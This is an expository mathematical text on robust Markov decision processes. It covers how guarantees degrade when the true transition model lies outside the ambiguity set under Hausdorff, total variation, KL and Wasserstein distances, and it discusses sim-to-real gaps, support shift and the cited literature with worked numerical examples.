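Let $\mathcal P$ and $\mathcal Q$ be rectangular sets at Hausdorff distance $\eta$. For any policy, the nearest kernel in $\mathcal Q$ to its worst kernel in $\mathcal P$ is at most $\eta$ away. The policy's values under these two kernels differ by at most $L(\eta)$, so its robust value over $\mathcal Q$ is at most $L(\eta)$ above its robust value over $\mathcal P$. Exchanging the sets gives the reverse inequality. This holds for every policy, so the optimal robust values also differ by at most $L(\eta)$. Since $L(\eta)\le\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, the optimal robust value is a Lipschitz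 function of the set, with constant at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is 9,900, so moving the set by 0.001 changes the optimal robust value by at most 9.9.

If the true model is treated as a set with one member, its Hausdorff distance to $\mathcal P$ is defined from two one-sided distances, $\varepsilon$ to the nearest member of $\mathcal P$ and $D$ to the farthest. The shortfall depends only on $\varepsilon$, while the regret bound depends on both.

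Chan and Mar (2015), in *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization*, proved a result of this kind outside decision processes, for problems that minimize a linear objective under linear constraints with uncertain coefficients. They also take the largest Hausdorff distance over constraints. The Hausdorff distance is useful here because it doesn't depend on how the members are labelled. A measure that compares constraints in order can put two identical problems $\sqrt2$ apart if two constraints swap places.

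The evaluation of a fixed policy fits their framework. Its robust value is the largest $v$ that satisfies

$$v(s)\ \le\ r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } p\in\mathcal P_{s,\pi(s)},$$

which is a linear problem with uncertain coefficients. Chan and Mar require a point that satisfies every constraint with some slack to spare. Discounting supplies one, because lowering every $v(s)$ by an amount $c$ adds slack of $(1-\gamma)c$ to every constraint. The longer the horizon, the less slack a given reduction provides.

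The optimal value and the set of nearly optimal solutions are Lipschitz in the uncertainty set, but the set of exactly optimal solutions can shrink abruptly. Similarly, a robust policy can change abruptly while its guaranteed value barely changes. When the machine's largest allowed breakdown probability is about 0.112, running and safe mode both have a robust value of 90, so a tiny change in the set can switch the policy from one to the other. If the machine never breaks, safe mode yields 10 less than running.

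For balls, the Hausdorff distance is at most the change in radius plus the shift of the centre. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, prove a bound of the same form for continuous-time systems, with Wasserstein distance in place of total variation. The change in robust value is at most a constant times that sum. Their proof requires the discount rate to exceed the rate at which nearby states can drift apart, because otherwise a small difference in position could grow faster than discounting reduces its weight.

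### Widening the set or subtracting a margin

A planner who suspects that the true kernel is up to $\varepsilon$ outside the set can either keep the set and subtract $L(\varepsilon)$ from the guarantee, or widen the set to include every kernel within $\varepsilon$ of it and plan again. The widened set contains the true kernel, so its robust value is a valid guarantee. It is also within Hausdorff distance $\varepsilon$ of the original set, so widening lowers the guarantee by at most $L(\varepsilon)$ and never gives a worse one than subtracting.

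For the machine, the gain over subtraction can be small. Widening every row by 0.01 in all directions allows a wreck after any step, whether the machine is in run mode, in safe mode or broken. The best robust policy still runs the machine and guarantees 47.9, compared with 45.5 from subtraction.

The gain is much larger if the planner knows which rows are doubtful. Suppose safe mode is well understood and only the row for run mode may be off by 0.01. Widening just that row lowers the robust value of running to 49.03, so the planner switches to safe mode and can guarantee 90. Subtraction cannot cause this switch, because it lowers every policy's value by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

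Both options require a value for $\varepsilon$, and a planner who knew it would probably have chosen a larger set. The subtraction formula is more useful as a curve, which gives the floor for every $\varepsilon$ without any new planning. The planner can then read off the largest error that keeps the floor at an acceptable level.

### Planning with a proxy for the right set

Sometimes a learner knows how the right set is defined but cannot compute with it. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) consider a learner who can draw samples from a simulator and knows a region of plausible errors around its transition probabilities, but never sees the probabilities themselves. The right set contains every valid distribution formed by adding an error from this region to the simulator's distribution. Because the learner can't tell which errors would make a probability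 negative or larger than 1, the algorithm uses a proxy set that also allows the errors that do.

Their measure of the mismatch is

$$\beta=\max_{s,a}\ \max_{y\in\text{proxy}}\ \min_{x\in\text{right set}}\ \|y-x\|_1 ,$$

the largest summed absolute difference between a point of the proxy and the nearest point of the right set. It is zero when every simulated probability is far enough from 0 and 1 for the whole region to be valid. It is also only one half of a Hausdorff distance. For a proxy that was too small, $\beta$ would be zero however much was missing, but here the proxy always contains the right set, so the other half vanishes. The theorem that uses $\beta$ is therefore about a set that is too large, whose cost is excess caution, and it does not limit the shortfall when the truth lies outside.

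The algorithm is a robust form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state from samples. At every update it adds the worst adjustment that the proxy allows. Roy and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes the estimates converge, and that their largest error, relative to the largest correct value, is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)},\qquad\text{provided that}\quad\gamma(1+\beta)<1 .$$

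The proviso is needed because of the invalid points. A valid distribution averages next-state values, so each update multiplies errors by at most $\gamma$. If some entries are negative, their absolute values can sum with those of the other entries to as much as $1+\beta$, and the limit rises to $\gamma(1+\beta)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem gives no guarantee once $\beta$ reaches 0.0101. The bound on relative error is already 98 per cent at $\beta=0.005$, and keeping it to 10 per cent requires $\beta$ below about 0.0009.

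The machine fails the proviso by a wide margin. Its nominal breakdown probability is zero, so a symmetric region with a summed absolute difference of 0.1 (0.05 in total variation) includes a breakdown probability of $-0.05$. Then $\beta=0.1$, and the theorem applies only for discount factors below 0.91. The proxy does no harm in this case, because raising the breakdown probability lowers the machine's value, so the worst case never uses a negative one. The theorem doesn't account for this because it measures the distance between the sets regardless of which points the worst case uses.

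Leaving out the robust adjustment can be much worse. Roy and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning, which does not account for the region of errors, can produce values whose error is as large as the correct robust values themselves.

The method extends to problems with too many states for a table, with a weighted sum of features approximating the values, but the conditions become very restrictive. Every kernel in the set must satisfy $\gamma\,p(s')\le\alpha\,P(s')$ for every next state, where $P$ is the transition probability under the policy that collects the data and $\alpha$ is a constant below 1. Summing over next states gives $\gamma\le\alpha$. If the proxy differs from the right set, the proof also requires $\alpha^2+\gamma^2\beta^2<\tfrac12$, which limits the discount factor to below 0.71, an effective horizon of under four steps. If the proxy is exact, $\gamma=0.99$ is allowed,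 but then no kernel in the set may give any next state more than about 1.01 times its probability under the data-collecting policy. A set that allows a transition missing from the data violates this condition, however small the transition's probability is.

Roy and colleagues run experiments on small control problems from the OpenAI Gym collection, such as crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole on a cart. They perturb the training model so that after every action, with probability $p$, the process jumps to a random state. This moves each row of the transition matrix by at most $p$ in total variation. They train robust and ordinary learners in the perturbed model, with $p$ between 0.001 and 0.3 in the reported comparisons, and test both in the unperturbed environment. They expect the robust learner's advantage to grow with $p$ while the region stays valid and to fade once the proxy extends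 beyond valid distributions, and they attribute the fading to $\beta$.

This is limited evidence about true models outside the ambiguity set. The paper chooses the size of the region by cross-validation and compares the best robust learner with the ordinary one, so the comparison shows that some region helps, but not that a region fixed in advance would. Average scores also vary erratically with the size of the region, which the paper attributes to the small number of samples in that search.

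### The part of the loss that data cannot remove

The two-part bound that Ramani proves for planners who sample from a proxy system has an explicit form. The next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as demand in an inventory problem. The planner draws $N$ samples of the disturbance from a distribution $\mu$, while the real system follows $\mu^\circ$. The ambiguity set is a ball of radius $\sigma$ around the observed frequencies. Whenever that ball contains $\mu$, the regret in the real system satisfies, from every starting state,

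$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \big(2\,\psi(\sigma)+d_{BL}(\mu^\circ,\mu)\big)\,\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The function $\psi$ converts the radius from whichever distance defines the ball into the bounded Lipschitz metric $d_{BL}$. This metric is the largest difference in expectation over test functions whose maximum absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. The constant is

$$\Delta=\frac{\|c\|_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{L_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_cL_F}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_F)},$$

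where $\|c\|_\infty$ is the largest cost per step, and $L_c$ and $L_F$ limit how steeply the cost and the next state change with the current state and the disturbance. The proof needs $\gamma L_F<1$, the discrete-time counterpart of the condition that Gim and colleagues impose.

More data shrinks the term $2\psi(\sigma)$. For Wasserstein balls and disturbances with $m\ge3$ dimensions, the radius needed for a given confidence eventually shrinks like $N^{-1/m}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data in three dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. The other term, $d_{BL}(\mu^\circ,\mu)$, is the mismatch between the two distributions, and it is zero only if they are equal.

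The constant in front is very large. With costs of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, $\Delta$ is at least 10,000 and the multiplier at least a million, so a mismatch of 0.0001 already makes the bound at least 100, the largest possible loss. Much of this comes from the proof, which treats the robust policy's choice at every step as a new error and counts each error over the whole remaining horizon. A more direct argument, similar to the regret bound above, reduces a factor of 100 to 2 at $\gamma=0.99$ under the same assumptions. The promised cost differs from both the robust policy's true cost and the best achievable true cost by at most $(2\psi(\sigma)+d_{BL})\Delta$, so the regret is at most twice that.

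The theorem's bound also adds the radius to the mismatch measured from $\mu$, so a larger ball always makes the bound worse, even when the ball is just large enough to include the true $\mu^\circ$. A planner who chose the radius to minimize this bound would make the set as small as the data allowed and give up protection against the shortfall.

### Whether anything can remove the mismatch

Ramani adds that reducing the error below the mismatch is generally impossible without additional assumptions, and cites *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The impossibility results in that paper are narrower than Ramani's claim, because each concerns a particular way of collecting data in the real system.

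A variant of Mastin and Jaillet's two-path problem shows how much a planner with no real data can lose. In the simulator, each step after choosing either path has probability $\varepsilon$ of leading to a state with reward 1/2 forever, and all other rewards are zero. In one possible true model, the same probability leads instead to a state with reward 1 forever on path A and to a state with no reward on path B. The other possible true model swaps the two paths. Both models are exactly $\varepsilon$ from the simulator, and choosing the wrong path loses $\gamma L(\varepsilon)$. Even a coin toss loses half of that on average, which is 24.6 out of 100 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$. If the ambiguity set contains both models, the robust value of either path is zero, which is a valid guarantee but gives no reason to prefer the right path.

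Wagenmaker and colleagues study how much experience on the real system helps. Their problems last $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and every row of the simulator's transition matrix is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. They start from the usual guarantee that the simulator's best policy loses at most $2H^2\varepsilon$ on the real system, about twice the sharper bound of Mastin and Jaillet when errors are small. They then consider a common method in robotics, which is to run that policy on the real system with some of its actions replaced by random ones and learn from the results. They construct a simulator and two possible real systems for which this method still loses at least $\varepsilon/32$ in one of the two, unless the number of trial runs is of order $2^H$, which is about a billion for 30 steps. It needs so many runs because random changes rarely produce the long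 sequence of actions that would distinguish the two systems.

In a second construction, an exploration policy covers everything that matters in the simulator, but the real system differs from the simulator in a way that never appears in the data this policy collects. However long the exploration policy runs, the final policy loses at least $\varepsilon$ in one of two possible real systems.

These lower limits are far below the upper bound. At $H=100$, the bound of $2H^2\varepsilon$ is 20,000 times $\varepsilon$. The constructions therefore prove that the loss from mismatch can persist, but not that it can be nearly as large as the upper bound allows.

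With better exploration the loss can be removed. Wagenmaker and colleagues train a collection of exploratory policies in the simulator, run each of them in the real system up to some step, and take random actions from there on. They prove that this finds a policy as close to the best as desired, with a number of real runs that grows polynomially in $H$. The additional assumptions are that a limited number $d$ of features describes the transitions, that some policy in the simulator can reach every direction of those features, and that

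$$\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H A^3},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\lambda$ measures how well policies in the simulator can cover the features.

That last condition requires a very accurate simulator. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/d$, with at least two features and two actions the condition implies $2H^2\varepsilon\le H/1024$. The simulator's best policy then already loses less than 0.1 per cent of the largest possible reward. The theorem removes this small loss, although it may be all the reward that can be earned in a task where success is rare and brings little reward. The theorem also requires a number of runs proportional to $H^{16}$, which is larger than $2^H$ for horizons of up to 108 steps.

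In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the simulator's best policy failed all six real trials, while learning from the exploratory policies' data succeeded in all six. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect that training over a range of simulator settings would not have closed such a gap, because no setting matches the real system.

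## Which measure of distance the guarantee depends on

The lower bound on a robust policy's value depends on how far the true kernel lies from the ambiguity set, a distance measured so far in total variation. Under another measure, the same kernel may be barely outside the set or infinitely far from it.

Every bound up to this point limits the same quantity, the error that a wrong row causes in the expected value of the next state:

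$$\sum_{s'}\big(P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,V(s').$$

TV limits this sum when the planner knows only the range of $V$. If the planner also knows that neighbouring states have similar values, a measure that depends on how far probability moves gives a smaller limit, because moving probability to a neighbour changes the sum little. Some other popular measures compare ratios of probabilities, which have no direct connection with value, so these measures limit the sum only because they limit TV.

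### Definitions

Let $\hat p$ be the next-state distribution at the centre of the planner's set for some state and action, and let $p$ be another distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence of $p$ from $\hat p$ are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')},\qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}\frac{\big(p(s')-\hat p(s')\big)^2}{\hat p(s')}.$$

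Both are infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to a state that $\hat p$ rules out. Neither is symmetric, and authors disagree about the order of the arguments for chi-squared, as Gibbs and Su (2002) warn in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*. Here the centre of the set comes second, as in Ramani's ambiguity sets.

Wasserstein distance is defined using a distance between states, such as metres between two positions. It is the smallest average distance that probability can be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It also equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the expectation of any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. So if $V$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance, the error in the sum above is at most $\ell$ times the Wasserstein distance.

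A sequence of distributions $p_n$ converges weakly to $p$ if the expectation of every bounded continuous function under $p_n$ converges to its expectation under $p$. For instance, the distribution with all its mass at $1/n$ converges weakly to the distribution with all its mass at 0. The Wasserstein distance between the two is $1/n$, but their TV distance is 1 for every $n$ because their mass is at different points.

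### Conversions to a common scale

Ramani's loss bound converts other measures of distance to the bounded Lipschitz metric $d_{BL}$. On the usual spaces, a sequence of distributions converges weakly exactly when its $d_{BL}$ distance to the limit tends to zero. The table gives Ramani's conversion function $\psi$ for seven measures, along with bounds in other directions from Gibbs and Su. Two of the measures have not been defined yet. Squared Hellinger distance is $\sum_{s'}(\sqrt{p(s')}-\sqrt{\hat p(s')})^2$. The Prokhorov metric is the smallest $\delta$ for which the outcomes of the two distributions can be paired so that they are more than $\delta$ apart with probability at most $\delta$.

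| If this measure equals $x$ | TV is at most | $d_{BL}$ is at most | Limit on this measure from TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $x$ | $2x$ | the same |
| Squared Hellinger | $\sqrt{x}$ | $2\sqrt{x}$ | $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ |
| KL | $\sqrt{x/2}$ | $\sqrt{2x}$ | none |
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12\sqrt{x}$ | $\sqrt{x}$ | none |
| Wasserstein | $x/d_{\min}$, finite state spaces only | $x$ | $\mathrm{diameter}\times\mathrm{TV}$ |
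| Prokhorov | no general limit | $2x$ | $\mathrm{TV}$ |
| Bounded Lipschitz | no general limit | $x$ | $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ |

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between two different states, and the diameter is the largest. If the diameter is infinite, a small TV distance does not limit the Wasserstein distance either. For example, suppose one model always stays put, while another moves $n$ units with probability $1/n$ and otherwise stays put. The TV distance between them is $1/n$, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for every $n$.

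Pinsker's inequality, the entry that converts KL to TV, lets a planner with a KL set use the floor from the last section. If the true model has a KL divergence of at most $\kappa$ from some member of the set at every state and action, the shortfall is at most $L(\sqrt{\kappa/2})$. Because of the square root, even a small divergence allows a large shortfall. At $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of 0.0001 allows a shortfall of 41, and keeping the shortfall below 10 requires a divergence below about 0.0000025.

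How closely the bound from Pinsker's inequality matches the actual TV distance depends on the probabilities involved. Changing a fair coin's chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.507 produces a divergence of 0.0001, which gives a bound almost equal to the actual TV distance of 0.007. But if the chance of a rare event rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the divergence is 0.00039 and the bound is 0.014, fourteen times the actual distance of 0.001. A planner who can compute TV directly should do so rather than rely on the bound.

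### A transition missing from every model

No function of TV distance bounds KL or chi-squared distance from above. Suppose that running the machine wrecks it with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves it working, but the nominal model gives a wreck probability zero. The true model is then at TV distance 0.001 from the nominal model but at infinite KL and chi-squared distance, so no KL ball around the nominal model contains it, however large the radius.

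A KL ball around this nominal model would contain no other distribution for run mode, because the nominal probability that the machine keeps working is 1. To allow ordinary breakdowns, the planner has to move the centre, say to a breakdown probability of 0.025. A large enough ball then includes even a certain breakdown after every step, under which running is still worth 50.3, but it includes no distribution with any chance of a wreck. Increasing the radius of a KL set lets the probabilities of known transitions change more, but it cannot add transitions that have zero probability at the centre.

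A planner can remove the infinity by giving the wreck a small positive probability in the nominal model. The measures then disagree by several orders of magnitude about how far away the truth is:

| Nominal wreck probability | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00019 | 0.0005 |
| one in a million | 0.001 | 0.0059 | 1.0 |
| one in a billion | 0.001 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0.001 | infinite | infinite |

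KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the true model lies within a KL radius of 0.013 even if the nominal model gives the event a probability of one in a billion. A chi-squared ball would need a radius of about 1,000 to include the true model. Gibbs and Su give the general relation, $\mathrm{KL}\le\log(1+\chi^2)$.

Reversing the arguments of KL also helps. The divergence of the nominal model from the truth is $-\log 0.999$, or about 0.001, because the sum includes only transitions that are possible under the nominal model. With this order of arguments, a set of radius $r$ includes wreck probabilities up to $1-e^{-r}$.

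The loss is still bounded when the KL distance is infinite, because the TV floor still holds. With a wreck probability of 0.001 and no ordinary breakdowns, running the machine earns 91.0 instead of the nominal 100. However, the planner cannot get this figure by any conversion from KL.

### Learning in states that training never reaches

A full TV ball contains missing transitions, but planning with one requires knowing what to do after such a transition happens, and training data may contain nothing about that. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this problem support shift in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. They study a learner who can act only in the nominal environment but wants the policy with the best worst-case performance over a TV ball around it.

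The construction has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In the nominal environment, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state, one action returns to the good state with probability $p$, and the other does so with a lower probability $q$. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

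Since the learner never sees the bad state, no amount of data distinguishes the two versions. But the worst kernel in a ball of radius $\sigma$ sends the good state to the bad one with probability $\sigma$, so choosing the wrong action for the bad state lowers the robust value by $\sigma(p-q)$ per episode. Any way of choosing loses at least half of that in one of the two versions, which is 0.04 per episode when $p=0.9$, $q=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Lu and colleagues extend the construction to longer horizons and prove that the total loss over $K$ episodes of length $H$ is at least of order $\sigma HK$, so the average loss per episode does not shrink as $K$ grows.

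The difficulty comes from how the learner collects data. A learner who could place the system in any state and sample what follows would soon find the better action. Lu and colleagues point out that even if the nominal environment occasionally reaches the bad state, with probability $2^{-H}$, the learner still needs exponentially many episodes.

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, prove a similar lower bound for several agents who each guard against the worst case in their own TV ball. They note that KL sets avoid support shift, since the worst case in such a set uses only transitions that the nominal model allows. This helps learning, but it also leaves the wreck out of every KL ball. The learner doesn't need to learn about the wreck because the set gives no protection against it.

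Rare transitions still increase the number of samples in Farhat and colleagues' KL bound, which is proportional to one over the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment. The bound grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, but a transition with probability exactly zero is excluded from the problem.

### Assuming that the worst state is worthless

Lu and colleagues make learning under TV balls possible again by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption. It removes the difficulty because the worst distribution in a ball of radius $\sigma$ moves probability $\sigma$ to the worst state, where it now contributes nothing. The remaining $1-\sigma$ stays on next states that the nominal model allows. In symbols,

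$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=(1-\sigma)\min_{p\in\mathcal B_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s'),$$

where $\mathcal B_{s,a}$ contains the distributions that give no next state more than $1/(1-\sigma)$ times its nominal probability. The right-hand side involves only transitions that the learner can observe. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds a nearly optimal robust policy in a number of episodes that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

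A more concrete condition, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a different purpose, is the existence of fail-states, which give no reward and cannot be left under the nominal model. Their existence implies a vanishing minimal value, but the converse is false. Lu and colleagues give a two-step example in which a state without reward has a nominal probability $\sigma$ of moving to a rewarding one. The worst kernel in the ball sets that probability to zero, so the state's robust value is zero even though it can be left under the nominal model.

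Either way, the assumption is that no decision matters once the worst has happened. This fits the wrecked machine, but it excludes problems like the two-state construction, where the bad state offers a real chance of recovery and a good policy must choose the right action to take it. Farhat and colleagues (2025) still assume fail-states for their TV results and call the assumption standard. In an inventory application, Lu and colleagues meet the condition by merging all emergencies into one absorbing state.

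Adding such a state to a problem that lacks one is harmless only if the radius is zero. With any larger radius, the ball includes models in which every state can move to the added one. If the machine's planner adds the wreck state and allows a TV error of 0.05 in every row, the worst case for running the machine is a wreck with probability 0.05 after each step. This effectively lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to $0.99\times0.95=0.9405$, and the guaranteed value drops from 95.28 to 16.8.

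The same change makes the guarantee much less sensitive to a truth outside the set. Suppose each $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is a full TV ball of radius $\sigma$ and the worst state has robust value zero. A truth at distance $\varepsilon$ lies in the ball of radius $\sigma+\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the policy's robust values over the two balls. The larger ball can move an extra $\varepsilon$ of probability from a state worth at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$ to the worthless one, and only the remaining $1-\sigma-\varepsilon$ carries later differences forward:

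$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}+\gamma(1-\sigma-\varepsilon)\,\Delta .$$

Solving for $\Delta$ limits the shortfall to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma-\varepsilon)},$$

which is $L(\varepsilon)$ when $\sigma=0$. With $\sigma=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 2.4, compared with 49.7 for a set about which nothing is known. A planner who has already allowed for total loss has little left to lose, though the promise is low to begin with.

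### Errors between neighbouring states

TV has the opposite weakness from KL. It can reach its maximum even when the error is harmless. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives the example of a deterministic system whose model predicts a slightly wrong next state. If a robot ends up a millimetre from where the model predicts, the TV distance between the true and predicted distributions is 1, and the TV bound allows a shortfall of 99 out of 100. More data does not help when the state is continuous, because observed frequencies cover only finitely many points and remain at TV distance 1 from any distribution with a density.

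With Wasserstein distance the bound can use the fact that the robot is nearly in the right place. Let $w$ be the distance from the truth to the set, defined as before but with Wasserstein distance in each row, and let $\ell$ be the steepest slope of the robust value $\underline V$ across states. In each row, the worst member of the set scores no more than the nearest member, and the nearest member scores at most $\ell w$ more than the truth. The argument that proves the ordinary guarantee then gives

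$$V^{\pi_R}_{P^\circ}(s)\ \ge\ \underline V(s)-\frac{\gamma\,\ell\,w}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the robust value changes by at most 10 per metre, a one-millimetre error causes a loss of at most 0.99. The planner can compute $\ell$ because it depends only on the robust value, not on the true model.

The size of $\ell$ depends on the dynamics. Suppose the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, and the next-state distributions of two states under the same action are at most $K$ times as far apart as the states. Then the slope of the optimal value in a single model is at most $L_r/(1-\gamma K)$ if $\gamma K<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound applies only if nearby states drift apart by less than about 1 per cent per step.

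Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, prove a linear bound under conditions of this kind. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The reward is Lipschitz in the state, action and next state, with constant $L_r$, and the true kernel is Lipschitz in the state and action, with constant $L_P<1/\gamma$. After summing their series, the best value in the true model exceeds the best robust value by at most

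$$\frac{2L_r\,(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it halves if the true model is the centre of the ball. With $L_r=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $790\varepsilon$ for $L_P=0.5$ and $39{,}800\varepsilon$ for $L_P=1$.

Neufeld and Sester assume that the true model is inside the ball, so their theorem bounds the loss from being cautious, not the loss when the true model is outside it. Their numerical example is also very mild. A player bets on whether the next toss of ten coins will show more heads than the last. The discount factor is 0.45, so the effective horizon is under two steps, and $L_P$ is zero because the next toss does not depend on the current state.

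The theorem does not cover cases where two nearby states have very different values. Suppose the planner describes the machine by a single number, with "working" at 0, "broken" at 1 and "wreck" at 1.01, perhaps because a wrecked machine and a broken one give almost the same sensor reading. Replacing a breakdown probability of 0.05 with a wreck probability of 0.05 moves the kernel by only 0.0005 in Wasserstein distance, but it reduces the value of running from 95.28 to 16.8.

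This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions fail. The broken machine returns to 0 and the wreck stays at 1.01, so two states 0.01 apart lead to outcomes 1.01 apart. That makes $L_P$ at least 101, above the 1.01 that the theorem allows. But Neufeld and Sester place the condition on the true kernel, which the planner does not know. A planner whose data contain no wrecks sees only smooth behaviour and has no reason to doubt that the condition holds. The floor with $\ell$ is safer in this respect. If the list of states includes the wreck with its value of zero, $\ell$ is about 9,400 and the bound on the shortfall is 467, so the planner can at least see that the bound guarantees nothing.

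### When models only converge weakly

Kara and Yüksel study how the planner's policy performs as a sequence of models approaches the truth. If the model is within TV distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every state and action, and costs lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. (Their formula has 2 in place of 4 because they define TV as twice the quantity used here.) The bound is twice the linear form of the bound for planning in the wrong model, but it requires no smoothness and also covers controllers who see only noisy observations of the state.

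The TV distance has to shrink uniformly over all actions. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the actions are numbers $u$ from 0 to 1, and the model's next state is uniformly distributed between $u^n$ and $1+u^n$. For each fixed action, the model converges in TV to the truth as $n$ grows. The true next state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, or between 1 and 2 if $u=1$. But the planner can always choose $u=e^{-1/n}$, which keeps $u^n$ at $1/e$ for every $n$, and the model then predicts a cost 22 per cent below the true optimum. Kara and Yüksel use this example to argue that both continuity of the optimal value and robustness of the policy can fail. It shows only that continuity can fail, because the chosen action is as good as any other in the true system.

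Even uniform weak convergence is not enough. In another of their examples, the state lies between −1 and 1, the controller picks −1 or 1, and the cost is the squared difference. In the true system, a state at either end jumps to one of the two ends at random, so the controller can match it forever at zero cost. In the model, the jump lands a distance $1/n$ short of the end. From any point that is not an end, both systems move to 0 and stay there, at a cost of 1 per step. Each row of the model is within $1/n$ of the true row in Wasserstein distance. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and a start at one end, the optimal cost is 0 in the true system and about 98 in the model. If the two systems exchange roles, a planner expects a cost of 0 and incurs about 98, however small the error.

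Kara and Yüksel restore continuity by requiring the model's next-state distribution to converge weakly to the true one even when the state and action also shift slightly as the model improves. If costs are bounded and continuous and the set of actions is compact, the model's optimal value then converges to the true optimal value.

The policy can still fail, for a reason similar to support shift. Kara and Yüksel construct a model in which only the highest-cost action takes the state from 0 to exactly 1. The other actions take it just below or just above 1. A policy that is optimal from 0 therefore never reaches 1 in the model and may do anything there, including taking the highest-cost action. The true system goes to 1 and stays there, so the policy incurs the highest cost at every later step when it could have incurred none. Requiring the policy to be optimal from every starting state, including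 states it would never reach from 0 in the model, prevents this failure. Restricting the planner to policies that vary smoothly with the state also works. So does suitable observation noise, because a controller that cannot distinguish 1 from nearby states cannot act differently there.

These results give no rate, but Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024) derive rates under Wasserstein distance in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*. For two models with the same costs, they prove that the optimal values differ by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the expected optimal value of the next state. If the optimal value is Lipschitz, that error is at most its Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance.

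The version without the slope needs no distance between distributions. It works with either model's optimal value, so the planner can use the nominal one. In the nominal model, a working machine is worth 100, a broken one 99 and a wreck nothing. TV gives the same distance for an error of 0.001 in the probability of a breakdown as for the same error in the probability of a wreck, but the bound is 0.099 for the breakdown and 9.9 for the wreck. The actual losses are 0.099 and 9.0.

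Zhou and colleagues also bound the regret and use the results to derive how many samples are needed to learn a model from a simulator or from a single run of the real system. They choose Wasserstein distance because models estimated from data converge in it under mild conditions but may not converge in TV. Their main condition is again that $\gamma K<1$.

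## Model error weighted by the states the policy visits

The bounds so far depend on the largest error in any row of the kernel. The exact difference in value weights each row's error by how often the policy uses that row.

### An exact identity

Take a policy that picks one action in each state, and let $V^\circ$ and $\hat V$ be its values under the true kernel $P^\circ$ and under a model $\hat P$. The one-step error in state $s$ is

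$$\delta(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(P^\circ_s(s')-\hat P_s(s')\big)\,\hat V(s').$$

It scores the next states by the model's values and measures how the expected score changes when the true probabilities replace the modelled ones. The recursion behind the simulation lemma can be arranged so that the true kernel carries the difference forward:

$$V^\circ(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\delta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\circ_s(s')\big(V^\circ(s')-\hat V(s')\big).$$

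Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly leaves only one-step errors. The error at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^{t+1}$, averaged over the states that the policy has reached by then in the true system. Let $d^\circ(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ be the occupancy, the discounted share of time spent in each state, which sums to 1. Then

$$V^\circ(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\circ(s)\,\delta(s).$$

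Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, derive the same identity in matrix form.

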